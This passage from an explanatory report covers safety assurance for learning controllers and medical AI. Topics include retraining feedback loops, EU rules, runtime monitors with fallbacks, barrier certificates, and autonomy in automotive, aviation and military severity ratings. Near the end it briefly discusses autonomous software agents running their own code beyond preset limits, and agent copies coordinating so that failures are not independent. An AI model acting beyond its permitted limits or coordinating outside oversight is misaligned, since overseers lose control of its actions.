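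Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using records of about 130,000 critical care admissions in two US health systems. They varied how often clinicians acted on a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity when they held its sensitivity at 90%, which would mean many more false alarms for the same number of correct warnings. When they simulated using a model for kidney injury and a model for deaths at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%. These figures depend on assumptions about clinicians' behaviour, so they are not a forecast for any particular hospital.

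A feedback loop can also corrupt the test that is supposed to catch a bad update. Suppose the imaging system highlights 90 of 100 cancers, and doctors take tissue samples only from the places it highlights. The hospital confirms 90 cancers and records the other ten patients as healthy, so the software appears to have found every cancer, a sensitivity of 100%. If it retrains on these records, it also learns that the ten missed cancers are healthy tissue. Specialists could prevent this by examining a random sample of images without seeing what the software highlighted, and by following patients for long enough to find cancers that everyone missed.

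Finding out whether a device's results were correct can take a long time. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose developers compare its results with doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. If the test retrained itself every month, it could go through 30 versions before the developers had all the diagnoses they needed to check the first.

### What European law requires

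Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers feedback loops. Developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn in service must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The article does not specify the measures, but the random sample of images described above would be an obvious one.

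Article 43(4) has a similar purpose to section 515C. High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, in which the developer or an independent body checks that they meet the law's requirements. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new assessment. But a change to a system that continues to learn in service does not count as substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the original assessment. The EU therefore accepts learning in service in principle, whereas section 515C does not mention learning. Neither provision includes a statistical test against bio-creep.

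These rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already came under EU safety laws. The 2026 Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

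Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies to machinery from 20 January 2027, has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A safety component is a part that protects people, such as a camera that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. An independent body must take part in assessing self-evolving components, so the manufacturer cannot simply declare that they meet the requirements. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A frozen network does not change by itself, so it would not count as self-evolving on an ordinary reading, but manufacturers may need clearer official guidance.

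The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could foreseeably develop as a machine changes its behaviour. They have to set limits for the safety functions, and the machine must not learn settings that could create a hazardous situation.

Some limits are easy to calculate. Suppose the camera and the robot together need 0.7 seconds to detect a person and stop the arm, and a worker might approach at 1.6 metres per second. The worker could cover 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres before the arm stopped. The system could learn to shrink its protective zone from 2 metres to 1.5 metres to avoid unnecessary stops, but it must never shrink the zone below 1.12 metres.

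Limiting what the camera's network learns about people is much harder, because no single number can rule out a dangerous change in the way that 1.12 metres rules out an unsafe zone. After many false alarms from pallets, the network might learn to ignore low, square shapes and then fail to recognise a kneeling worker. The arm would not stop for that worker, even though the protective zone was still the right size.

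### Why factory safety standards exclude online learning

The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains what the standard requires when engineers change a system. They must first analyse which safety functions the change could affect, then check again that the system meets its requirements and is suitable for its intended use before returning it to service.

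A network that learns online keeps changing while the machine is running, so engineers cannot do these checks. The IET therefore concludes that online learning that can affect safety is "not consistent with conventional functional safety standards". Engineers could still use the images that triggered the robot camera's false alarms to train a new version, and install it when the factory next shuts down for maintenance.

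Change plans could make this process faster, because engineers could prepare much of the analysis in advance and automate many of the tests. The IET recommends automated tests that check each changed model against the original pass criteria. But tests may miss side effects elsewhere in the factory, which IEC 61508 also requires engineers to look for. For example, a faster camera might stop the robot more abruptly and make it drop what it is carrying.

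ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety. It addresses how directly an AI system can affect safety, and how far engineers can justify the technology using existing safety principles. According to the IET's summary, engineers should apply existing standards wherever they can. Where they can't, they should identify equivalent principles and show that these provide the same protection. If that also fails, they should use the AI only where it cannot affect safety.

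The robot's brakes and wiring could follow the existing standards. The frozen network in the camera would need a separate justification based on its data and testing. If engineers could not justify it, they could use a conventional light barrier to stop the arm when someone came too close, and let the camera slow the robot early to avoid unnecessary stops. The camera might then be able to keep learning, if it could not interfere with the barrier.

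A technical report offers guidance, not requirements. In September 2023, ISO and IEC approved work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the report into preliminary requirements. The IET gave 2026 as the planned publication date. In the meantime, the IET sees no general agreement on what would be enough to show that AI is safe in these systems.

### What approval in advance can and cannot solve

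Under a change plan, the authority reviews the rule for accepting updates instead of every update, so a manufacturer can improve a device without waiting for a new review each time. Because the manufacturer has to set the pass marks in advance, it cannot lower them after seeing disappointing results. Change plans work best when the changes are predictable, the tests are reliable and nobody needs the update urgently.

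Change plans are much less useful for a damaged aircraft, because the change it needs is unforeseen and urgent. A plan could let a controller adjust itself within fixed limits, but checking every setting within those limits would be as hard as it was for the F-15's networks.

The policies that Feng and colleagues tested also cover only software that informs doctors, not software that gives treatment, which regulators would have to judge by patient outcomes. A doctor may still notice a tumour that image-reading software misses, but an insulin pump that learns to give too much insulin may endanger the patient before anyone has reviewed the dose.

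Even for an image reader, a bad update can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a group of hospitals scans 10,000 people a month, of whom 100 have cancer. An update passes its tests but lowers the real sensitivity from 92% to 90%, so the software misses two more cancers a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospitals would need results from about 1,200 cancers. That would take a year, even if they learned immediately which patients had cancer. By then the software would have missed about 24 more cancers, and if it updated itself monthly, it would have changed another dozen times.

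## Runtime assurance and the learning controller behind a fixed safety monitor

Runtime assurance uses a simple, fixed monitor that overrides the learning controller before the system reaches an unsafe state. NASA's F-15 used an early form of it. In a vehicle, the monitor has to act on individual commands because a vehicle that learns to brake too late could kill someone the same day, whereas hospitals may take a year to notice that an update has made their software slightly worse.

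### Using an untrusted program safely

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. In a dissertation supervised by the computer scientist Lui Sha, Crenshaw (2008) traces its principle to Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. That paper describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if they let it only rearrange the list's items, not add, delete or change them. A small, verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final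 answer is correct whatever the fast program does, so that program could even keep learning.

A controller is harder to check, because there is often no quick test of whether a steering command is the right one. But a monitor may be able to work out whether the vehicle could still be brought to safety afterwards. A Simplex system has these parts:

- The untrusted controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is always safe.
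- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers understand well. It may do no more than stop the machine.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the untrusted controller's command would lead to. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through, even if it looks odd. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

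Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an airline example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in many conditions, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws Boeing developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. Neither controller learns in flight, so the 777 is evidence for the two-controller design but not for adding online learning to it.

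### The last moment to brake

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, call it vital to estimate this set, since the fallback probably cannot recover the system from outside it.

Imagine a vehicle whose fallback simply brakes in a straight line. If the vehicle is moving at speed v, the brakes take τ seconds to respond, and they then slow it at a rate of a, the distance it needs is

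vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres. The vehicle is therefore in the recoverable set if an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, but not if it is 40 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second the vehicle needs only 12 metres to stop, so the set depends on both speed and distance.

The monitor has to act a little before the edge of the set. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the learning controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the vehicle could travel about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 45.3 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to intervene when about 47.3 metres remain.

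Now suppose that rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². The vehicle needs 4 + 80 = 84 metres, but the monitor still waits until 47.3. Even if it acted at exactly 44 metres as originally calculated, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40) ≈ 14.1 metres per second

or about 51 km/h. The monitor and the fallback would both have worked as designed. The mistake was in the number that engineers used to design them.

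A real machine may need a more complicated description of the recoverable set. For a balancing pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated a safe region with Lyapunov's method, which is also the basis of the stability proof for the F-15's networks. For a rover, it is hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles.

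### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM turned this approach into an aircraft standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft.

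It calls the untrusted part the complex function and puts four fixed parts around it. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a switch selects which commands the aircraft follows, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. In the braking example, the input manager would check the distance reading, the monitor would compare it with 47.3 metres, the switch would disconnect the learning controller, and the recovery function would brake.

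In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft revision of the standard, which they worked on. Engineers may let the complex function operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. If the vehicle's distance sensor fails in fog, for example, the engineers have to add another sensor or forbid driving in fog. They also have to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery function near the threshold, so the monitor might take over at 47.3 metres but return control only when the road is clear for 60 metres.

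The fixed parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. If a failure of the function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet Level A, but the learning controller does not have to. This moves much of the certification effort to parts that existing methods can handle. Engineers can trace and test the 47.3-metre requirement as they would in any other aircraft software. The result still holds after the learning controller changes its weights, because it does not depend on them. ASTM also intends the standard to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little new approval as possible.

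A calculation with invented numbers shows why the fixed parts need such a high level. Suppose the learning controller gives a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours, and the fixed parts fail to stop one such command in a million. If these failures are independent, an accident happens about once per billion hours. But after more learning, the controller might give a dangerous command every hour, which would raise the accident rate to about one per million hours. The controller's good record therefore doesn't justify a weaker monitor.

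The fixed parts also have to keep working if the learning software crashes or uses too much computing time. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip but in two isolated environments, each with its own operating system. Without such isolation, a fault in the learning software could disable the safety functions.

### A learning controller that has flown

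One of the standard's examples comes from an experimental drone that had flown for about two decades. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, its controller used a multi-layer neural network to learn how the real aircraft differed from the model used to design the controller. The guarded controller therefore learned in flight.

The safeguard was a human safety pilot, who took over if the aircraft behaved badly. These flights show that a team can operate a learning controller with an independent fallback, but they did not test an automatic monitor. A safety pilot can react to an odd movement that no rule covers, whereas a fixed monitor checks only for conditions that engineers programmed into it. But the pilot has to notice the problem and respond in time.

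An FAA software specialist contributed an example in which a machine-learning autopilot keeps improving in flight. An automatic system overrides the autopilot if it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. The example is a worked design, not a report of flight tests.

### Barrier functions

The braking monitor lets the learning controller do anything until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a smoother intervention. It gives each state a number, B, that is positive or zero in the permitted region and negative in every unsafe state. For the vehicle, ignoring the 0.2-second delay, a suitable choice is

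B = d − v²/10

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v²/10 is the braking distance. B is then the number of metres to spare.

The vehicle uses up v metres of road per second, while braking at a rate of b shortens its braking distance by bv/5 metres per second. B therefore changes at the rate

−v + bv/5

The rule is that this rate plus αB must never be negative, where α is a positive number that engineers choose. With α = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the rule gives these limits:

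| Distance to obstacle | B | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² or more |

The vehicle may use up its margin quickly when the margin is large, but only slowly as B approaches zero. At zero, B cannot fall further. A vehicle that starts with B at zero or above and always follows the rule therefore never hits the obstacle. The rule never requires braking harder than 5 m/s², so the brakes can always provide the required deceleration, as long as the road has the grip that engineers assumed.

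A function like B is called a certificate because it proves that the system is safe if B meets the conditions everywhere. For a drone flying among hundreds of others, nobody may be able to write a formula for B, so researchers train a neural network to produce it, often together with the network that controls the drone. During training, they penalise the certificate network wherever it breaks a condition.

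But training checks only a sample of states, so the network might break a condition at a state between them. A verifier has to check the whole range of states before the certificate proves anything. As with the combinations of the F-15's weights, there are too many to check one by one. Verifiers use methods that avoid this, but those methods still fail on large networks.

### Checking a certificate during operation

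A machine passes through only a tiny part of its possible states in a single journey. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check the certificate only around the states the machine could reach soon. At each step, their monitor calculates a region that must contain the machine's next few seconds of movement. If this region touches an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the relevant parts of the certificate's boundary and triggers the fallback if a condition fails.

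The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with a new command every 100 milliseconds. An ordinary verifier took 50 seconds to check the smallest certificate network, and after two hours it had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

For a certificate that the ordinary verifier had already found faulty, the monitor detected violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary, because the predicted region grows as the monitor looks further ahead and includes places the satellite would never have gone.

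The only information the monitor needs about the controller is the limits of its commands. This suits a controller whose weights keep changing, although the experiment used one trained in advance. The average check time of 16 milliseconds is promising, but the monitor's guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time, and some could still be too slow. Henzinger and colleagues note that the number of checks can rise near the certificate's boundary, where a late result would matter most.

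### Repairing a certificate

If a monitor finds that a certificate is wrong, the next step is to repair the certificate. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) added the states their monitor flagged to the training data for both the controller and its certificate. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others.

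The repair raised the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe region around other drones from 93.99% to as much as 99.13%. In each two-minute run, the time inside that region fell from about seven seconds to about one at best, a large improvement but still far from what an aircraft would need. A simpler method that retrained the controller only on actual safety violations reached 96.61%, so monitoring the certificate as well was useful. Yu and colleagues retrained the networks between runs, not during flight, and their method does not guarantee that the repaired controller is safe.

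*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to guarantee safety after a new obstacle appears. The method changes the original controller and certificate only in a box around the obstacle. It first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate network. If that isn't enough, it also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both for the box. A final check covers movement into and out of the box.

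They tried this on four simulated systems, adding five obstacles to each, and the repair succeeded every time. The times for the first three obstacles, in seconds, were:

| System | Retraining everything, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test system B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| Test system B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
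| Car climbing a hill | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

Full retraining did not succeed within the two-hour limit for any of the second or third obstacles. Where full retraining did succeed, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average, though only about 3.5 times faster for the car. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average score was 16.2% lower than the original controllers'.

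These times would be acceptable for a mining vehicle that can stop and wait, which is close to the use Lv and colleagues have in mind. An aircraft could not wait 15 minutes for a new certificate. The method also needs a correct model of how the machine moves, so it can account for a new rock on the road but not for damage that changes how the vehicle steers.

### Bad sensors and missing hazards

A monitor cannot prevent a collision with something it does not detect. It can also act too late if the vehicle's sensor is wrong. If the sensor overstates every distance by 10 metres, a monitor set to act at 44 metres would act when the obstacle is 34 metres away, and the vehicle would hit it at 10 metres per second. A learning controller that uses the same sensor will probably make the same mistake at the same time, so the monitor and controller are not independent.

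The input manager in F3269 is meant to deal with this by checking whether readings are consistent with one another. If a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle at 20 metres per second, the measured distance should fall by 2 metres every 0.1 seconds, so a reading that doesn't change is suspicious. But a constant error of 10 metres would pass this test, because the readings would still fall at the right rate. Detecting it would require a second sensor of a different type.

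In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu designed a monitor inspired by F3269 for a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft using a wing-mounted camera. In a flight simulator, they considered dirt or an insect partly covering the lens. Their design can compare the network's outputs with independent data and switch to another steering method or stop the aircraft. The network did not learn during operation. If it did, they say, the monitor should also check values inside the network, which would make it less independent of the learning software than a monitor that checks only commands.

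A monitor also protects only against hazards on its list. The braking monitor classifies a stationary vehicle as safe, even if it has stopped on a railway crossing. Engineers can add a rule about railway crossings, but only if they think of it. In a fenced-off mine, where the main hazards for a vehicle are collisions and steep edges, the list of hazards is much shorter than the list of things a neural network might do. This common defence of monitors is less convincing for a busy city street, or for an aircraft with damage that nobody foresaw.

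### When damage disables the fallback

A fixed fallback is least reliable after damage, which is also when learning in operation could help most. For example, a burst tyre makes a vehicle pull to the left, and the learning controller gradually learns to steer slightly to the right. When an obstacle appears, the monitor hands control to a fallback that brakes with the steering straight, and the vehicle swerves left into oncoming traffic. The learning controller might have stopped safely, so the override causes the accident.

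Engineers can design and test a fallback that works with a burst tyre, and do the same for every other kind of damage on their list. F3269 allows the monitor to choose from several fallbacks, as long as it always makes one clear choice. But each new fallback needs its own tests, and the monitor has to identify the damage correctly to choose the right one. There may be no suitable fallback for damage the engineers didn't foresee.

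Some fallbacks need very little control. In a German project on cargo drones, the monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated one. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the route over unpopulated land already keeps the risk low. For such a drone, coming down in an empty field can count as a safe outcome even if the drone is destroyed, but an aircraft with passengers needs a fallback that can land it.

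Runtime assurance is most convincing when a controller learns to save fuel or compensate for gradual wear and the original fallback controller still works. After severe damage, switching back to the fallback may be more dangerous than leaving the learning controller in charge, even though nobody has certified what it has learned.

### When the monitor intervenes too often

Engineers could make the braking monitor safe in the rain by always assuming braking of 2.5 m/s². It would then intervene at 84 metres or more, even on a dry road. In traffic where vehicles usually leave 60-metre gaps, the fallback would brake the vehicle most of the time, so what the learning controller had learned about driving smoothly would be of little use.

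He and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they set limits for their taxiing aircraft. The simulated aircraft broke a limit of 30 feet (9 metres) from the centreline on almost every run, and a limit of 40 feet on about half. A loose enough limit would avoid nearly all interventions, but could let the aircraft leave the runway.

Lv and colleagues tested constant overriding by comparing their repair method with a shield, a monitor that corrects unsafe commands as they arise. On test system B1 with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs. Its checks and corrections took 573 seconds of computing, while repairing the certificate once per obstacle took 96 seconds. The shielded system succeeded in 97% of its runs and the repaired system in 100%, but the shielded system's average score was only about 6% lower. Overriding was therefore inefficient in this test, but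 it kept most of the controller's benefit. They also consider shields well suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

Frequent overrides can be a useful warning. A marked-up edition of the standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows that the 2017 version treated repeated use of the fallback in one mission as a possible sign of a faulty complex function. That version also advised manufacturers to minimise false alarms, because they undermine users' confidence. A manufacturer could combine these points by switching the learning off after, say, three overrides in an hour and investigating the cause.

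Overrides can also corrupt the learning. If the controller commands acceleration but the fallback brakes, an update law that doesn't account for the override will adapt as if the acceleration command had slowed the vehicle. The simplest remedy is to pause learning during an override. Another is to learn from the command the vehicle actually followed, just as the newer controller for the simulated X-15 excluded the part of its error that came from saturated control surfaces.

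### Keeping the safety argument up to date

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One claim in the vehicle's assurance case might be that the fallback can always stop it within 44 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second. That claim depends on the assumption that the brakes provide at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. Engineers normally check such assumptions before approval, but rain, wear or damage can make them false later.

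In a continuous assurance case, the argument changes as evidence arrives from service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda rather than a tested method, proposes something similar for the boundaries between neural networks and the rest of a system. Engineers would write down what each component assumes and what it should deliver. They would give these documents version numbers and update them as the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from its use change. A component would also have to report when it is uncertain. For example, if a distance sensor reports a possible error of 10 metres either way, the monitor can act 10 metres earlier.

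The vehicle could check its own braking assumption by measuring how quickly it slows each time it brakes hard. Suppose it measures only 2.5 m/s². The claim about 44 metres is now false at 20 metres per second, but it is true again if the vehicle keeps its speed below about 14.3 metres per second, because

14.3 × 0.2 + 14.3²/(2 × 2.5) ≈ 43.8 metres

The vehicle could lower its speed limit automatically, and engineers could certify that rule in advance because a lower limit always shortens the stopping distance. A rule that raises the limit again is harder to certify, because a few good stops on a dry road are little evidence of how well the vehicle will brake on an icy one.

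## Why autonomy can make a malfunction worse, and how standards score it

A fixed monitor protects only against the hazards that engineers thought to include. A person watching the same machine can sometimes deal with hazards they missed, for example by driving a stopped vehicle off a railway crossing. This is the main reason to expect worse consequences when a system acts without a human. But autonomy usually comes with other changes, such as more control authority and longer periods without supervision, and some of these make harm more likely without making it more severe.

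### When nobody catches the error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The automatic braking does nothing. If the driver brakes, the car slows at 8 m/s². The outcome depends on when the driver starts:

| Driver brakes | Distance left for braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 second | 16 m | The car stops with almost 4 m to spare |
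| After 1.5 seconds | 9 m | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) |
| Never | None | 14 m/s (50 km/h) |

A driver who brakes after 1 second prevents the accident. Such drivers make harm less probable but don't change the severity of the accidents that still happen. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds still hits the pedestrian, but with only about a quarter of the energy, so the harm is less severe. A car without a driver loses both the reduction in probability and the reduction in severity.

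People also deal with failures that have nothing to do with AI. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues note in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that losing communication or propulsion may be harder to manage when no humans are present. If a ship's engine stops near rocks, the crew can drop anchor or try to repair it. An uncrewed ship can do only what its designers prepared it to do. Handing control back to a human at that point may not help either. McDermid and colleagues think this can be impracticable or even unethical when a system is outside its intended conditions.

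A system can also act too fast for a person who is present and paying attention. In the test of a false nose-up command on NASA's F-15, the forces kept rising after an automatic limit had disconnected the neural networks, and a pilot would have reacted even later. Speed raises severity when the damage grows during the time a person needs to respond. It can also reduce severity when the system is working, because automatic brakes can start sooner than a driver can brake.

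### More authority, longer hours and many copies

A steering function that a driver supervises can often manage with gentle movements, because the driver will make any sharp turn. A car without a driver needs the full range of steering. Suppose the supervised function can push the car sideways at no more than 1 m/s², and the driverless car can do so at 5 m/s². If each steers the wrong way for one second, the sideways movement is

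½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5 metres, or ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 metres

With 0.9 metres to spare on each side, the first car is still in its lane and the second is in front of oncoming traffic. The second car's extra authority raises the severity, even with a driver in the car, because the same mistake can now cause a head-on collision. Autonomy and authority often increase together because a system that replaces a person must be able to make every movement the person would have made.

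Running for longer without attention mostly affects the probability of a malfunction causing harm, rather than the severity of that harm. A machine that works all night has more time to malfunction, but if it hits someone, the hours it ran beforehand don't make the collision worse. The exception is harm that builds up over time. If a faulty pump delivers 2 units too much of a drug every hour, a nurse who checks it hourly will find the fault before the patient has received much more than 2 extra units. If the nurse checks every eight hours, the patient could receive 16 extra units.

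The same software can also run in thousands of machines. Suppose 1,000 cars with the same braking fault each encounter a pedestrian in the conditions that trigger it. If drivers catch the error 90% of the time, there are 100 collisions, and without drivers there are 1,000. Removing the drivers makes collisions more frequent, but each one is about as severe. A shared fault makes a single event more severe only if many copies of the software fail at once, for example if several hundred driverless cars stop and block the roads to a hospital.

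Online learning could make such a shared failure less likely if every car learns separately. But if the cars pool what they learn, one bad update can reach the whole fleet.

Autonomy raises similar questions for software agents, which are AI programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on computers. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits, and think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They base this on a review of products and research rather than accident rates, and consider risk as a whole, not just severity. Copies of an agent could also make a single event larger if they exchanged messages and acted together. An assessment of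 one agent would miss this if the assessor assumed that the others would fail independently.

### How aviation counts the crew

Aviation engineers classify failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, including how well the crew can cope. Under the FAA's definition, a minor failure condition requires only crew actions that are "well within their capabilities", such as a routine change of flight plan. A major one, under the US regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous one causes so much workload or physical distress that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. A catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The European definitions, as the training company Sassofia (2024) gives them, use much the same wording.

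An autopilot might have a fault that slowly rolls the aircraft to the left when it should be flying level. On a clear day, the pilots notice the tilted horizon, disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, so the failure might be minor. During a busy approach in cloud, the same fault could take up so much of their attention that the failure becomes major or hazardous. If there is no pilot, on board or on the ground, and no other safeguard, the same fault keeps rolling the aircraft until it crashes, and the failure is catastrophic.

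In aviation, the claim that autonomy makes malfunctions more severe is partly true by definition. A malfunction's severity class includes an estimate of what the crew will do, so removing the crew can raise the class even if the autopilot's behaviour does not change. The higher class is reasonable, because the aircraft is in more danger, but it is not separate evidence that autonomy leads to worse accidents.

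### How carmakers count the driver

In cars, engineers who follow the functional safety standard ISO 26262 rate the driver's ability to cope separately from severity. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by engineers at Qualcomm, list the three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.
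- Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally control the event, to C3, where they would find this difficult or impossible.

A table converts these ratings into an assurance level from ASIL A to ASIL D, or into QM (quality management) if the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. When all three ratings are at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything lower gives QM.

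Failing to brake for a pedestrian could easily kill, so its severity is S3. Cars in cities encounter pedestrians all the time, so the exposure is E4. The controllability depends on who could still brake:

| Who could prevent the collision | Controllability | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver with plenty of time | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| A driver who has to react quickly | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
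| Nobody, or a driver who would probably be too late | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The severity is S3 in every row, so the grade rises only because a malfunction becomes more likely to end in a collision. Suppose drivers would prevent 99 of every 100 collisions in the top row, 90 in the middle row and none in the bottom row (invented figures). Then 100 malfunctions would cause 1, 10 and 100 collisions, respectively. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as automation increases, because drivers will be less able to help.

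Under ISO 26262, autonomy can make a malfunction more dangerous without making it more severe. Separating the two helps engineers see which problem they need to solve. But it is a simplification, since the driver who braked after 1.5 seconds made the collision less severe without preventing it.

The grade also depends on a realistic judgement of what the driver can do. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its sensors misjudge the road, the function may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. They labelled the safety goal for this hazard QM because the driver remained responsible for the car, but legal responsibility does not help a driver get their hands back on the wheel faster. The researchers also rated the hazard S2 and C2, meaning it could cause severe injuries and drivers could normally control it.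 With those ratings, the table gives QM if the situation is rare but ASIL B if it is common (E4).

ISO 26262 also leaves a gap for neural networks, because it covers only malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. If every part works as designed but the network does not recognise a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers foreseeable misuse and functions that are inadequate for the situation. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should examine AI components under ISO 21448 even if those components have no ASIL.

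### How the US military scores control by software

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), replaces probability with control when engineers assess software. They can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves, but there is rarely a comparable record for new software. They therefore put each software function into one of five control categories:

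- Autonomous software controls hardware in a way that leaves no chance for anyone or anything else to detect an error and prevent the accident.
- Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. This category also includes displays that a person must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or has several independent safeguards behind it.
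- Influential software provides safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- The last category is for software with no effect on safety.

Crossing the category with the severity of the possible accident gives an index. Software with an index of 1 needs the most analysis and testing, and software with an index of 5 needs no special safety work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
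|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A driverless car that could fail to brake for a pedestrian would be in the top left corner, with an index of 1. Adding a separate emergency brake might make the main braking software semi-autonomous, but its index would still be 1, because a death is possible and the safeguard might fail. A system that only warns the driver about pedestrians would also get a 1 if the driver had to act on the warning immediately, since a driver who relies completely on a warning is nearly as exposed to its errors as one whose car brakes by itself.

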